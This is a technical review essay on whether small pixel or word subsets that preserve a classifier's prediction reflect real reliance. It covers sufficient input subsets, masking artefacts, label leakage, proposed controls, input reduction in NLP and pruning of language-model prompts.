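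Carter and colleagues mapped the SIS pixels for 1,000 validation images and found them concentrated along the borders, which they took as a sign that the network "relies heavily on image backgrounds". Their supplementary results give some reason to doubt this. On CIFAR-10, Batched Gradient SIS also tended to select pixels near the edges, even when it removed one pixel at a time, while the original search on the same ResNet18 produced a different map. With ResNet20, even the original search left a band of pixels along the bottom edge. The researchers traced this band to the way the program broke ties, and when they broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. They reply that the maps correctly show what is sufficient, because every subset passed a check on the network. That's true, but the fact that certain pixels are sufficient doesn't establish that the network relies on them.

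Changing the background while keeping the object tests reliance more directly. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted objects cut from photographs onto new backgrounds and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers. Li used half of them to find the most harmful way to pair eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background. The classifiers in this half were 51 percentage points less accurate on airplanes against buildings than against plain grey, but lost about 2 points at most on dogs.

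Li then tried the worst pairing on the other half, using new photographs. Pasting can confuse a classifier, so he counted only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy barely changed when he pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds. They averaged 43.7% accuracy on the worst pairing, compared with 50.3% on random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds. Most of the drop came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. So ImageNet classifiers rely on backgrounds, but much more for some classes than for others. Li replaced whole backgrounds, so his test didn't measure how much a thin border or scattered pixels matter.

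### Training new networks on the selected pixels

A network might respond confidently to a few dots because it was never trained on masked images and has no sensible way to handle them. In that case, a new network would learn little about the label from the dots. To test this, Carter and colleagues reduced all the training and test images to their selected pixels, trained new networks on the reduced training images with the true labels, and measured accuracy on the reduced test images. They did the same with randomly chosen pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 5% of pixels kept on CIFAR-10 (the first three rows) and 10% on ImageNet.

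| Network | Original network, whole images | Original network, selected pixels | New network, selected pixels | New network, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3 | 77.2 | 73.9 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50 | 76.1 | 45.1 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

On CIFAR-10 the new networks did almost as well with 51 selected pixels as the originals did with whole images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns that carry over from training images to test images, and that the original networks' confidence was not just a calibration problem.

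On ImageNet, the selected pixels added fairly little over random ones. The headline accuracy was 71.4%, but a network trained on a random tenth of the pixels reached 64.5%. The random pixels did better, at 85.4% against 83.7%, when an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. A random tenth of an ImageNet photograph is nearly 9,000 pixels spread over the whole picture, which may be enough for a rough version of it. The original ResNet50 also lost far more accuracy on its selected pixels than Inception v3 did, reaching only 68.4% even with 20% of the pixels.

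Pixels chosen by one network architecture also worked for training another. Carter and colleagues tried all six combinations on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies between 92.1% and 94.9%, from which they infer that the selected pixels hold predictive signals regardless of architecture. Oddly, ResNet20 reached 94.9% when trained on ResNet18's selected pixels, but only 92.5% on whole images. ResNet18, normally the better network, reached just 92.5% on ResNet20's pixels. Accuracy seems to depend on which network chose the pixels, which may be a sign of label leakage, where the choice of pixels reveals the label independently of their content.

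Retraining also doesn't establish what the original networks used. When the researchers gave whole CIFAR-10 images to the networks trained on selected pixels, accuracy fell to about 21% for the two ResNets and 42% for VGG16. They point out that whole images are very unlike anything these networks had trained on, and that the retrained networks may rely on different features from the original ones.

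### What people and other networks make of the pixels

Carter and colleagues asked four volunteers to classify 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, to check that the pixel subsets meant nothing to people. The networks had classified all 100 correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers saw the images first with 5% of the pixels, then 30%, then 50%.

The volunteers' average accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2%. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% on whole images. The researchers suggest that colour explains why they beat chance with so few pixels, since blue sky narrows the options to airplanes, ships and birds.

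Four people is a small sample, but the gap between their 19% and the networks' 93 to 95% is too large for that to matter much. The comparison also favors the networks, because the search chose the pixels to suit them. The volunteers had no practice with masked images and got almost a third of the answers wrong even with half the pixels visible, so some of their difficulty must have come from the masking itself.

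Other networks did only slightly better than the volunteers. Carter and colleagues used one ResNet18 to find the 5% subsets, which it classified with 94.8% accuracy. They then gave the subsets to three other networks trained on whole images. A ResNet20 got 29.2% right, a VGG16 got 27.5%, and a second ResNet18, which differed from the first only in the randomness of training, got 25.8%.

This makes the human result look less like a contrast between people and machines, because most of what the first ResNet18 found in those pixels was specific to that network. It also seems to conflict with the retraining result, in which networks of any design learned to classify images from the same kind of subset. Carter and colleagues reconcile the two by saying that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that predict the label, and each network learns some of them. A new network can learn the pattern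 in a set of selected pixels if it trains on nothing else, but a network trained on whole images has probably learned others. Alternatively, the subsets may exploit quirks in how one network handles masked images, while the new networks learn from something else, such as which pixels were selected.

A later test on sound gave a similar figure. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, reduced audio clips to a minimal set of frequencies that preserved one model's classification. Across five models that recognize ten genres of music, the other models agreed with that classification about 26% of the time. They describe their work as the first study of this question in any domain, but the 2021 paper had already addressed it for images.

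### What Carter and colleagues conclude

Carter and colleagues conclude that overinterpretation is a common failure of networks trained on popular benchmarks and comes from spurious signals in the training data. Training a network only to minimize its errors does not steer it toward the outline of a ship rather than a few pixels if both predict the label. The paper also criticizes interpretability methods that favour explanations people find plausible. If a network relies on scattered pixels, a faithful explanation of its decisions should look meaningless to people.

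In *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem". The article suggests training on objects photographed against uninformative backgrounds. It also proposes using the search as a check before deployment. If the smallest subset that a driving system accepts as a stop sign is a tree branch, the car might stop in the wrong places.

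Plain backgrounds would remove cues such as the bamboo and the pizza plate, but they may not help with scattered pixels, which may lie on the object itself. The transfer result also suggests that the data may not be the only cause. Two ResNet18s were trained on the same photographs, yet the pixels that were enough for one to classify an image were mostly not enough for the other. The data may permit many such cues, but the randomness of training seems to affect which ones a network responds to.

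### Vision transformers and newer models

The averages and accuracies in the 2021 study all come from convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them with an attention mechanism, have since become a standard alternative. Carter and colleagues also ran Batched Gradient SIS on one transformer with 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The examples they show look much like those from Inception v3, but they give no averages. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports that on transformers the gradient search also finds confident subsets for randomly chosen wrong labels.

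No one seems to have directly replicated the 2021 study, with its backward selection, retraining and human test, on vision transformers or on vision models from 2025 and 2026. Several studies have used other methods to measure minimal sufficient parts of images for newer networks. Their results differ a good deal, partly because they define sufficiency differently.

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 square patches and removed patches by blurring them. They looked for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's confidence on the whole image. The 13 networks they compared needed an average of 5.5 to 8.8 patches, or 11% to 18% of the picture. Transformers mostly needed more patches than convolutional networks, but those trained partly to imitate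 a convolutional network needed the fewest of all.

Removing patches from one of these sets lowered confidence gradually in most transformers. Convolutional networks tended to lose confidence abruptly, but they had more alternative sets. Much of this difference came from how the networks normalized their internal signals. When Jiang and colleagues gave ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the batch normalization common in older ones, the number of partial sets that kept at least half the confidence fell by almost 80%.

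The study used large patches partly to keep the search from finding adversarial patterns. A patch can show an eye or a wheel, so these sets may be meaningful to a person, and the study provides little evidence about overinterpretation in the strict sense.

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran a search program called ReX on 15 ImageNet models, some with over a billion parameters. ReX starts with large blocks of the image, divides the important ones into smaller blocks, and ranks pixels by how much they contribute to the classification. It then reveals pixels in that order until the model's top class is the same as for the whole image. The revealed pixels covered on average 5% of the image for one ConvNeXt-V2 model, 5.4% for the billion-parameter transformer EVA Giant, 10% to 16% for three ordinary vision transformers, and 23% to 25%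 for three Inception models.

So large modern models can also classify an image from very little of it, and by this measure they need less than older ones. But the result depends on the search method. ReX needed 24% of the image for an Inception v3, while Batched Gradient SIS needed 9% for the same architecture, even though it had to reach 90% confidence and ReX sets no minimum. ReX probably needs more because it favours connected regions. Its sets almost always overlap the object as people outline it, unlike the border pixels reported in 2021.

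Kelly and colleagues also found that different models' sets had little in common. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes, so identical sets score 1. The average was between 0.14 and 0.30 for the best models of each type. They didn't test whether one model's set would work on another, and low overlap doesn't prove that it would fail.

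Without a confidence threshold, a set of pixels can count as sufficient even when the model's confidence is very low. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, used ReX on a ResNet50, a MobileNet and a small transformer called Swin-T. On average, about 4% of the image was enough to preserve the top class. But for one photograph of a washbasin, the ResNet50's confidence was 0.04 on the sufficient pixels, compared with 0.6 on the whole picture. Sets that also matched the original confidence, and whose removal changed the classification, took up about 53% of the image. The ResNet50 classified a small set of pixels from another photograph as a ladybug, but revealing at most 20 more pixels from that photograph changed the classification to a newt.

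## Whether the evidence lies in the pixels or in the search

Carter and colleagues infer from networks' confidence on a few dozen pixels, and from the retraining result, that networks rely on such pixels and that these pixels form real patterns in the benchmarks. The confidence isn't in doubt, because anyone with the network can check it. The inference is less certain, because the network may behave erratically on mostly blank images, the search may be able to find pixels that favour any class, and the choice of pixels may reveal the correct class to a new network trained on them.

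### Masked images are unlike anything in training

A convolutional network can't process an image with holes in it, so masking has to fill each hole with some value, which the network treats as part of the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the effect by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. As they removed patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a masked photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The crossword label fits the black squares but is unrelated to the visible parts of the flatworm. Once a quarter of an image was black, most of the network's wrong answers were unrelated to what the image showed.

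The visible parts were still informative. A small vision transformer, which can leave patches out of its input, usually kept its original answer when large parts of the picture were missing. When its answer did change, the new answer tended to be a related class, such as sea slug for the flatworm. The ResNet's answers also became much steadier after Jain and colleagues retrained it on photographs with half the patches blacked out.

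In the supplementary results of Carter and colleagues, the original Inception v3 classified only 0.75% of ImageNet photographs correctly from a random tenth of their pixels, while a network of the same design reached 64.5% after training on images masked this way. The pixels held much information that the original network couldn't use because it hadn't been trained on such images. Its response to a masked image is therefore weak evidence of how it classifies a whole one.

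This distortion mostly pulls predictions away from the original class, so it should make small sufficient subsets harder to find. But backward selection compares all the available masks at every step and keeps the one that leaves confidence highest, so it can find unusual arrangements in which the blank areas support the original class. If black squares can make a classifier label a flatworm as a crossword, some arrangement of dots on a uniform background might be labeled as a ship.

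*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses a pair of measures that would help here. Sufficiency is the confidence that the model loses when only the chosen features $S$ remain:

$$\text{Suff} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(\text{Replace}(x, S))$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, and Replace fills in everything outside $S$. A score near zero means that $S$ is sufficient under that filling. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops when the chosen features are removed and the rest are kept. Carter and colleagues report only sufficiency. For an SIS of 25 pixels, the comprehensiveness test would blank only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, leaving it far closer to the training data than the sufficiency test does. A large drop in confidence would be good evidence that the model relies on those pixels, but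 a small drop would be ambiguous because other pixels might supply the same evidence, as in the ruler-or-border classifier.

Retraining on masked images resolves this objection to the claim about the data, but not to the claim about what the original networks use when they classify whole photographs.

Carter and colleagues also trained networks with a random fifth of the pixels blanked, and these networks needed larger subsets of pixels to reach the same confidence. The researchers suggest that the blanking disrupts spurious signals. Training with blanked pixels may also stop a network from using the blanks themselves as evidence, in which case some of the original overinterpretation was an artefact of masking. Leaving patches out of a transformer's input can't resolve this, because that method removes only whole patches and the subsets consist of single pixels.

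### A search can find evidence for any label

The appendix to *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* describes an experiment with four random photographs from ImageNet's validation set and five random labels: gibbon, black widow, common iguana, shovel and Australian terrier. The researchers ran the gradient version of the SIS search on a vision transformer, targeting each label on each photograph. All 20 searches found a sparse subset of pixels that the transformer assigned to the target label with over 90% confidence.

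The researchers compare the search to an adversarial attack, because it can make the model produce an unexpected output from a given image. They conclude that an SIS need not contain the pixels that led to the original decision. The demonstration is small, and it shows pictures of the subsets without giving their sizes. But the search succeeded on every random label, which is hard to dismiss. If almost any photograph contains a sufficient subset for "shovel", then finding one in a photograph of a shovel is weak evidence about how the model recognizes shovels.

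The search can do this because there are so many images to choose from. Keeping exactly 51 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph can produce about $10^{87}$ different images, and the number is far larger for an ImageNet photograph.

On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues used the exhaustive search and aimed it only at the predicted class. The exhaustive search does little to prevent the search itself from creating the evidence, because it is more precise than the gradient version and so should be better at raising confidence in any class the investigator chooses, right or wrong. The size of the images may matter more, since 1,024 pixels give the search fewer combinations to choose from than the transformer's 50,000 or so.

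When the search targets the predicted class, it starts out tied to the original decision, because every pixel is visible and the network is confident for its usual reasons. That tie can weaken as the search removes pixels. On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues were surprised to find that the gradient search often removed the most salient pixels first. The predicted class is also an easier target than a random one, because confidence only has to stay high. This makes the existence of a sufficient subset less surprising without making its pixels more meaningful.

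Retraining again offers some support for the original interpretation, because if the search had found a different accidental pattern in each photograph, training on thousands of them would not help with new ones. But the search may find much the same accidental pattern in many photographs. Suppose that one ResNet18 happens to classify a certain arrangement of blue and grey dots as a ship. A search aimed at "ship" will tend to extract that arrangement from every photograph it can, in both the training and test sets, and a new network can learn to recognize it. If the search could extract the same arrangement from photographs of deer, the pattern would come from the search's target and not from ships.

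### How the choice of pixels can reveal the label

Label leakage can occur even when the selected pixels don't resemble anything. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case in L2X, a method that trains two networks together. One network, the selector, receives the whole image and chooses a few pixels. The other, the predictor, classifies the image from those pixels. With one pixel per MNIST digit, L2X was right 96% of the time. One pixel's value isn't enough to identify a handwritten digit, but the selector can classify the digit first and then pick a pixel whose position encodes the answer. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best strategy for such a pair is to select at most one feature when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training rewards small selections.

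Backward selection has no partner network to develop a code with, but its choice of pixels can still leak the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which the label is which side of the picture an object is on. Any sensible method will select pixels on that side, so a new network can learn the label from the position of the blank area and ignore the object.

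To separate the two sources of information, let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask and $x_S$ the masked image. The mutual information $I(C; x_S)$ measures how much the masked image reveals about the label, and it limits the accuracy that a new network can reach. Expanding the joint information $I(C; x_S, M)$ in both possible orders gives

$$\underbrace{I(C; x_S)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C; x_S \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x_S)}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

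Feature information is what the pixel values add once the mask is known, and mask information is what the mask reveals by itself. The mitigator is what the mask would still add once the masked image is known. If the masked image reveals the mask, the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full. This nearly always happens when masked pixels are filled with the dataset average, as they were by Carter and colleagues, because few original pixels have exactly that value. In a test by Rong and colleagues, a network with only three convolutional layers told filled pixels from original ones with almost no errors.

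They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. The masks came from eight methods that score pixels by importance, and the best results reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. These masks didn't come from backward selection, and an importance map may trace an object's outline, which 51 scattered dots can't do. The dots could still carry a class signal, because a choice of 51 pixels out of 1,024 can encode up to 288 bits, and naming one of ten classes takes only 3.3.

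*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested the same idea on artificial data with known logical rules, so it was clear which inputs mattered. On the datasets based on exclusive-or, the masks consistently encoded information in the inputs they blanked out.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example with two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label that is their sum. One feature's value is not enough to determine the sum. The selector in their example shows at most one feature but still reveals the label every time, because its choice of what to show also carries information.

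| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Normally, learning that the second feature is 1 would leave the sum at either 1 or 2. Here the sum must be 1, because the selector would have shown the first feature if both had been 1. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector does not leak if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the selected values. Backward selection fails this condition because whether it keeps a pixel depends on the pixels it removes. By their account, no earlier method seems to meet the condition either, so the important question is how much a method leaks.

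### Leakage and the retraining result

Carter and colleagues sensibly aimed the search at the predicted class, not the true one. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that a method that uses the true label can produce selections that predict the label better, on average, than the whole input does, while one that uses the predicted class can't, because the prediction is computed from the input. A method that uses the predicted class can still make that class look more probable than the whole input warrants, by hiding the evidence against it. One of their examples is a hospital note that a patient "denies chest pain". Hiding the word "denies" might raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

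On CIFAR-10, leaking the predicted class is almost as good as leaking the label, because the networks' predictions are right more than 92% of the time. Such a leak would also explain why accuracy after retraining follows the network that chose the pixels. The same happens on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other damage. ResNet20 networks get 69.4% of these right from whole images, but 75.1% after training on ResNet18's pixels, which is also what ResNet18 gets from whole images. The ResNet20 networks probably benefit from a judgement that ResNet18 made with the whole image available, since they are unlikely to find more in 51 pixels than in all 1,024.

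The ImageNet results show another sign of leakage. Counting the top five guesses instead of the first raised Inception v3's accuracy by 21 points after training on random pixels, but by only 12 after training on selected ones. We would expect this difference if the selection kept the evidence for one class and discarded the evidence for competing classes.

Leakage could also explain why the pixels transfer poorly but retraining succeeds. Other networks trained on whole photographs were less than 30% accurate on the pixels chosen by one ResNet18, and their training hadn't taught them how its choices relate to classes. A new network can learn this relationship because it is trained on thousands of those choices with their labels. The relationship also holds on the test set because the ResNet18 processed each whole test image before choosing its pixels. A high score therefore shows that the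 ResNet18's prediction can be preserved in 51 pixels, but not that 51 pixels are enough to identify the object without a network that has seen the rest.

None of this proves that leakage produced the result. Carter and colleagues' explanation, that different networks learn different patterns, predicts the same combination. Random crops and flips of the training images would also blur the simplest kind of code, one with a fixed position for each class, but they lowered the new networks' accuracy on selected pixels by only 0.2 to 1.4 points, which counts against such a code.

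However, the networks trained on selected pixels with these crops and flips got only 11% to 14% of whole images right, close to chance, while networks trained the same way on random pixels got 21% to 37%. Both groups had seen only 5% of each training image, so unfamiliarity with whole images doesn't explain the difference. The networks trained on selected pixels seem to have learned little about how the objects look. The comparison is less clear without the crops and flips, because VGG16 then did better on whole images after training on selected pixels than after training on random ones.

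### Controls that could settle the matter

Four experiments on CIFAR-10 would help to separate these explanations.

| Control | Result that would favour real evidence in the pixels | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new network on the masks alone | Accuracy near 10% | Almost 80%, on importance-map masks (Rong and colleagues) |
| Give the selected pixels to a network trained on random masks | Accuracy far above its 50% or so on random pixels | None with SIS pixels |
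| Choose pixels without using the predicted class | Accuracy still near 93% | 50% to 54%, on random pixels (Carter and colleagues) |
| Aim the search at a random label | No subset, or a much larger one | 20 successes out of 20 on ImageNet, with the gradient search |

High accuracy from masks alone would mean that retraining could have succeeded without any pixel values. Low accuracy would be less conclusive, because a selector can also reveal the label through which pixel values it shows. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives the example of a dataset in which every picture of a fruit or a fish appears exactly once in each class, so no picture is evidence for either class. A selector can still signal one class by always showing a fruit and the other by always showing a fish. Similarly, it could signal "airplane" by keeping only the blue pixels of a photograph,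 even if they were scattered so evenly that the mask revealed nothing about the label.

A related approach hides the mask. Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. Two versions of the same retraining test had ranked importance methods with almost no agreement (a rank correlation of −0.01), and this change raised the correlation to 0.61. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, use random values from the data instead. They point out that a fixed filling can lead a jointly trained selector to omit the feature that matters. If ice cream sells only above 25°C, for example, blanking the temperature on every hot day reveals to the predictor that the day is hot. With 95% of an image missing, though, averaging would turn the remaining 51 pixels into a blurry image, and random values would surround them with noise.

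A network trained on random masks never sees the selector's choices during training, so it can't learn a private code. EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, is trained this way, with each feature hidden half the time. Carter and colleagues already trained suitable networks on a random 5% of the pixels, but they report these networks' results only on random pixels and whole images. Running them on the selected pixels would take little work, though a good score would not rule out leakage. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that explanations designed to encode a text's predicted label could pass EVAL-X. One method chose words by how strongly they were associated with that label, which is much like keeping only the blue pixels.

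Choosing pixels without using the predicted class is difficult. Jethani and colleagues (2023) recommend features that keep all the class probabilities close to the original. But when a network gives one class 99%, matching those probabilities mostly means keeping that class high, so the result would hardly differ from ordinary backward selection. Random pixels avoid the problem, but a better method might find more informative ones. Such a method could use the same pixel positions for every image, since a mask that never varies can't reveal anything about a particular image. SUWR, a method by Oosterhuis and colleagues, is more flexible. It reveals features in steps and bases each choice only on those it has already revealed, so the hidden ones can't influence the selection. If either approach reached 90% with 51 pixels, the evidence would have to be in the pixels.

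Running the search with random labels as targets would probably be the most informative control. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* provides a formal basis for this control. A classifier called Arthur receives features from either Merlin, who tries to convince it of the right class, or Morgana, who tries to convince it of a wrong one. If Arthur almost never fails against either, the selected features fully determine the class on a set that covers nearly all the data. This guarantee doesn't apply to the transformer in the 20 searches, because it fails against Morgana.

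For CIFAR-10, the control could use the original networks and the exhaustive search. If the predicted class needs 25 pixels and a random class needs 30, the small size of an SIS is little evidence about how the network normally makes decisions. If a random class needs 300, the small size is specific to the predicted class. One could then train new networks on the subsets found for random labels, using those labels as targets. Random labels are unrelated to a photograph's content, so any accuracy on test images above the 10% expected by chance would have to come from the search. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

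## Removing words until the answer changes

Researchers can delete words from a text without replacing them, so they avoid the filler values that complicate experiments on images. People can also read the shortened text and judge whether it still makes sense. In 2018, models trained for a single language task often gave the same answer after researchers cut a question to one or two words that meant little by themselves. Researchers can also remove more than half the text of some prompts for large language models without changing the output, but this is weaker evidence of a fault because many of the removed words may have been redundant.

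### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced input reduction, a form of backward selection that deletes words for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Let $x$ be a text, $y$ the model's prediction and $x_{-i}$ the text without its $i$-th word. The importance of that word is the confidence that the model loses without it:

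$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Like BackSelect, the procedure removes the least important word at each step, but it stops when any further deletion would change the prediction. It has no confidence threshold, so confidence may fall as long as $y$ remains the most probable answer.

To avoid running the model once per word at every step, Feng and colleagues estimated importance from a gradient, much as Batched Gradient SIS later did for pixels. The model represents each word as a vector, $e_i$, and to a first approximation, setting this vector to zero lowers confidence by

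$$g(x_i \mid x) \approx e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(y \mid x)$$

The approximation ignores that deleting a word also moves its neighbours together, but the researchers report that it gave the same words as the exact calculation.

Deleting only the least important word at each step can stop the shortening too early, when a different deletion would have allowed a shorter text. The method therefore also uses beam search, which follows several partly shortened versions at once and considers deleting any of the five least important words, or fewer once the text is short.

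They tested three tasks in which a model receives two inputs, and shortened only one of them:

- In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. They shortened the question.
- In SNLI, it decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened the hypothesis.
- In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened the question.

The reduced texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

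One SQuAD paragraph says that Nikola Tesla took $100,000 from John Jacob Astor IV to develop a lighting system, but used it to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model gave the right answer with 0.78 confidence. Input reduction cut the question to "did", and the model gave the same answer with 0.91 confidence.

A second example shows where the process goes wrong. The paragraph says that before the Super Bowl, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The table gives the model's confidence in where the answer starts and ends. The model's answer is Stanford at every step.

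| Question | Confidence (start, end) | Next word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
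| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

The first deletion removes "Broncos", the word the gradient ranked as least important, yet the question can't be answered without a team name. The paragraph's wording may explain the ranking. It uses "practiced at" for the Broncos and "used" for the Panthers, so a model that matches the verb could find Stanford without the team's name.

In an SNLI example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The model was 0.977 confident that the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" contradicts the premise, and still 0.706 confident when the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing". The natural reading of "dancing" agrees with the premise, so the one remaining word is evidence against the model's answer.

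### How people did with the reduced texts

For each task, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples the model had classified or answered correctly. They gave the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. The models' accuracy was 100% on both, because reduction preserves the prediction. The table shows the workers' accuracy in percent or, for SQuAD, their F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer. The last column shows results for texts reduced using models the researchers had fine-tuned to behave better.

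| Task | Full text | Reduced text | Reduced text, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

Workers also compared each reduced text with a version of the same length made by deleting words at random. They preferred the reduced text 54% of the time on SQuAD, 42% to 51% on SNLI and 62% on VQA, so most of the reduced texts seemed hardly more meaningful than random ones.

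The SNLI results are less clear. Averaged over the three labels, accuracy fell from 69% to 47%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. The abstract's claim that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label is therefore too strong for this task.

Feng and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct answer a high probability, and includes no fragments that should make it unsure. The model therefore never learns to lower its confidence when a word like "Broncos" disappears, so the deletions continue until the question is nonsense. Stopping training earlier would not have fixed this, because reduction gave similar results on versions of the SQuAD model saved throughout training.

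Overconfidence doesn't explain why a model keeps one particular answer as words are removed. A model with a different architecture made the same prediction as the original on 81.3% of 150 reduced SNLI examples, far more than the third or so expected by chance. The sparse pixels selected using one CIFAR-10 network transferred much less well. The SNLI models probably relied on some of the same evidence, such as words that tend to occur with a particular label in that dataset.

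### Training models to be unsure about fragments

If models are overconfident because they never learned to be unsure about fragments, more training should help. Feng and colleagues reduced all the training examples and then fine-tuned each model to maximize

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ runs over the reduced examples and $\lambda$ sets their weight. $H$ is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when every answer is equally probable. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary examples, and the second makes it unsure about the fragments.

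On SQuAD, the average reduced question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, while accuracy on full questions went from 77.4% to 78.0%. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Accuracy also held up on the other tasks, but the reduced inputs grew less, from 1.50 to 2.20 words on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA.

People generally understood the new reduced texts better, though not for neutral SNLI pairs. Some of this improvement must come from the new texts being longer. But on SQuAD, workers also preferred them to random deletions of the same length 63% of the time, up from 54% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts gave no such benefit, so the choice of fragments mattered.

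### Shortening prompts for language models

A language model's output can be many tokens long, which makes "the same prediction" a more demanding condition. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, Wikipedia passages averaging 39 tokens and had it continue each one by choosing the most probable token at every step. They then deleted tokens from each passage one at a time, keeping a deletion only if the model still produced exactly the same continuation.

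The deletions removed 61% of the tokens on average. In 95% of the prompts, they included at least one of the last ten tokens as well as earlier text, but the final token almost always stayed. One passage ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continued "of which would come from the Treasury." It gave the same continuation when "the Government for" was deleted from the prompt. The shortened version is ungrammatical but easy enough to follow. Shuffling the remaining tokens, however, almost always ruined the continuation.

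These 208 passages were an unusual sample because the researchers kept only those for which they had found an "evil twin", the paper's main subject. An evil twin is a string of apparent nonsense that produces the same continuation as a natural prompt. Such continuations may be easier to trigger than most. However, pruning also removed 57% of the tokens from a larger set of 2,473 passages on the smaller Pythia-1.4B.

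Alfageeh and colleagues applied ddmin, the segment-deleting method from software testing, to a 1,749-character prompt. The prompt used a worked example to teach a model to turn requests for Python functions into lists of constraints and logical formulas. They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two temperatures (settings for how random the output is). They counted a deletion as harmless if the model still produced the original formulas for two test requests in both the first run and a repeat.

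Ddmin removed 65.3% of the characters on average, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. It removed more for larger models, by about 4.3 percentage points for every additional 10 billion parameters, but size accounted for only about half of the variation. Gemma-2-9B could do without 68% of the prompt on average, while Mistral-Small, which is more than twice as large, could do without only 44%. The paper reports that model "family" accounts for 91% of the variation, but the analysis gives each of the six models its own category, so the result shows that the models differ consistently, not that family is the reason.

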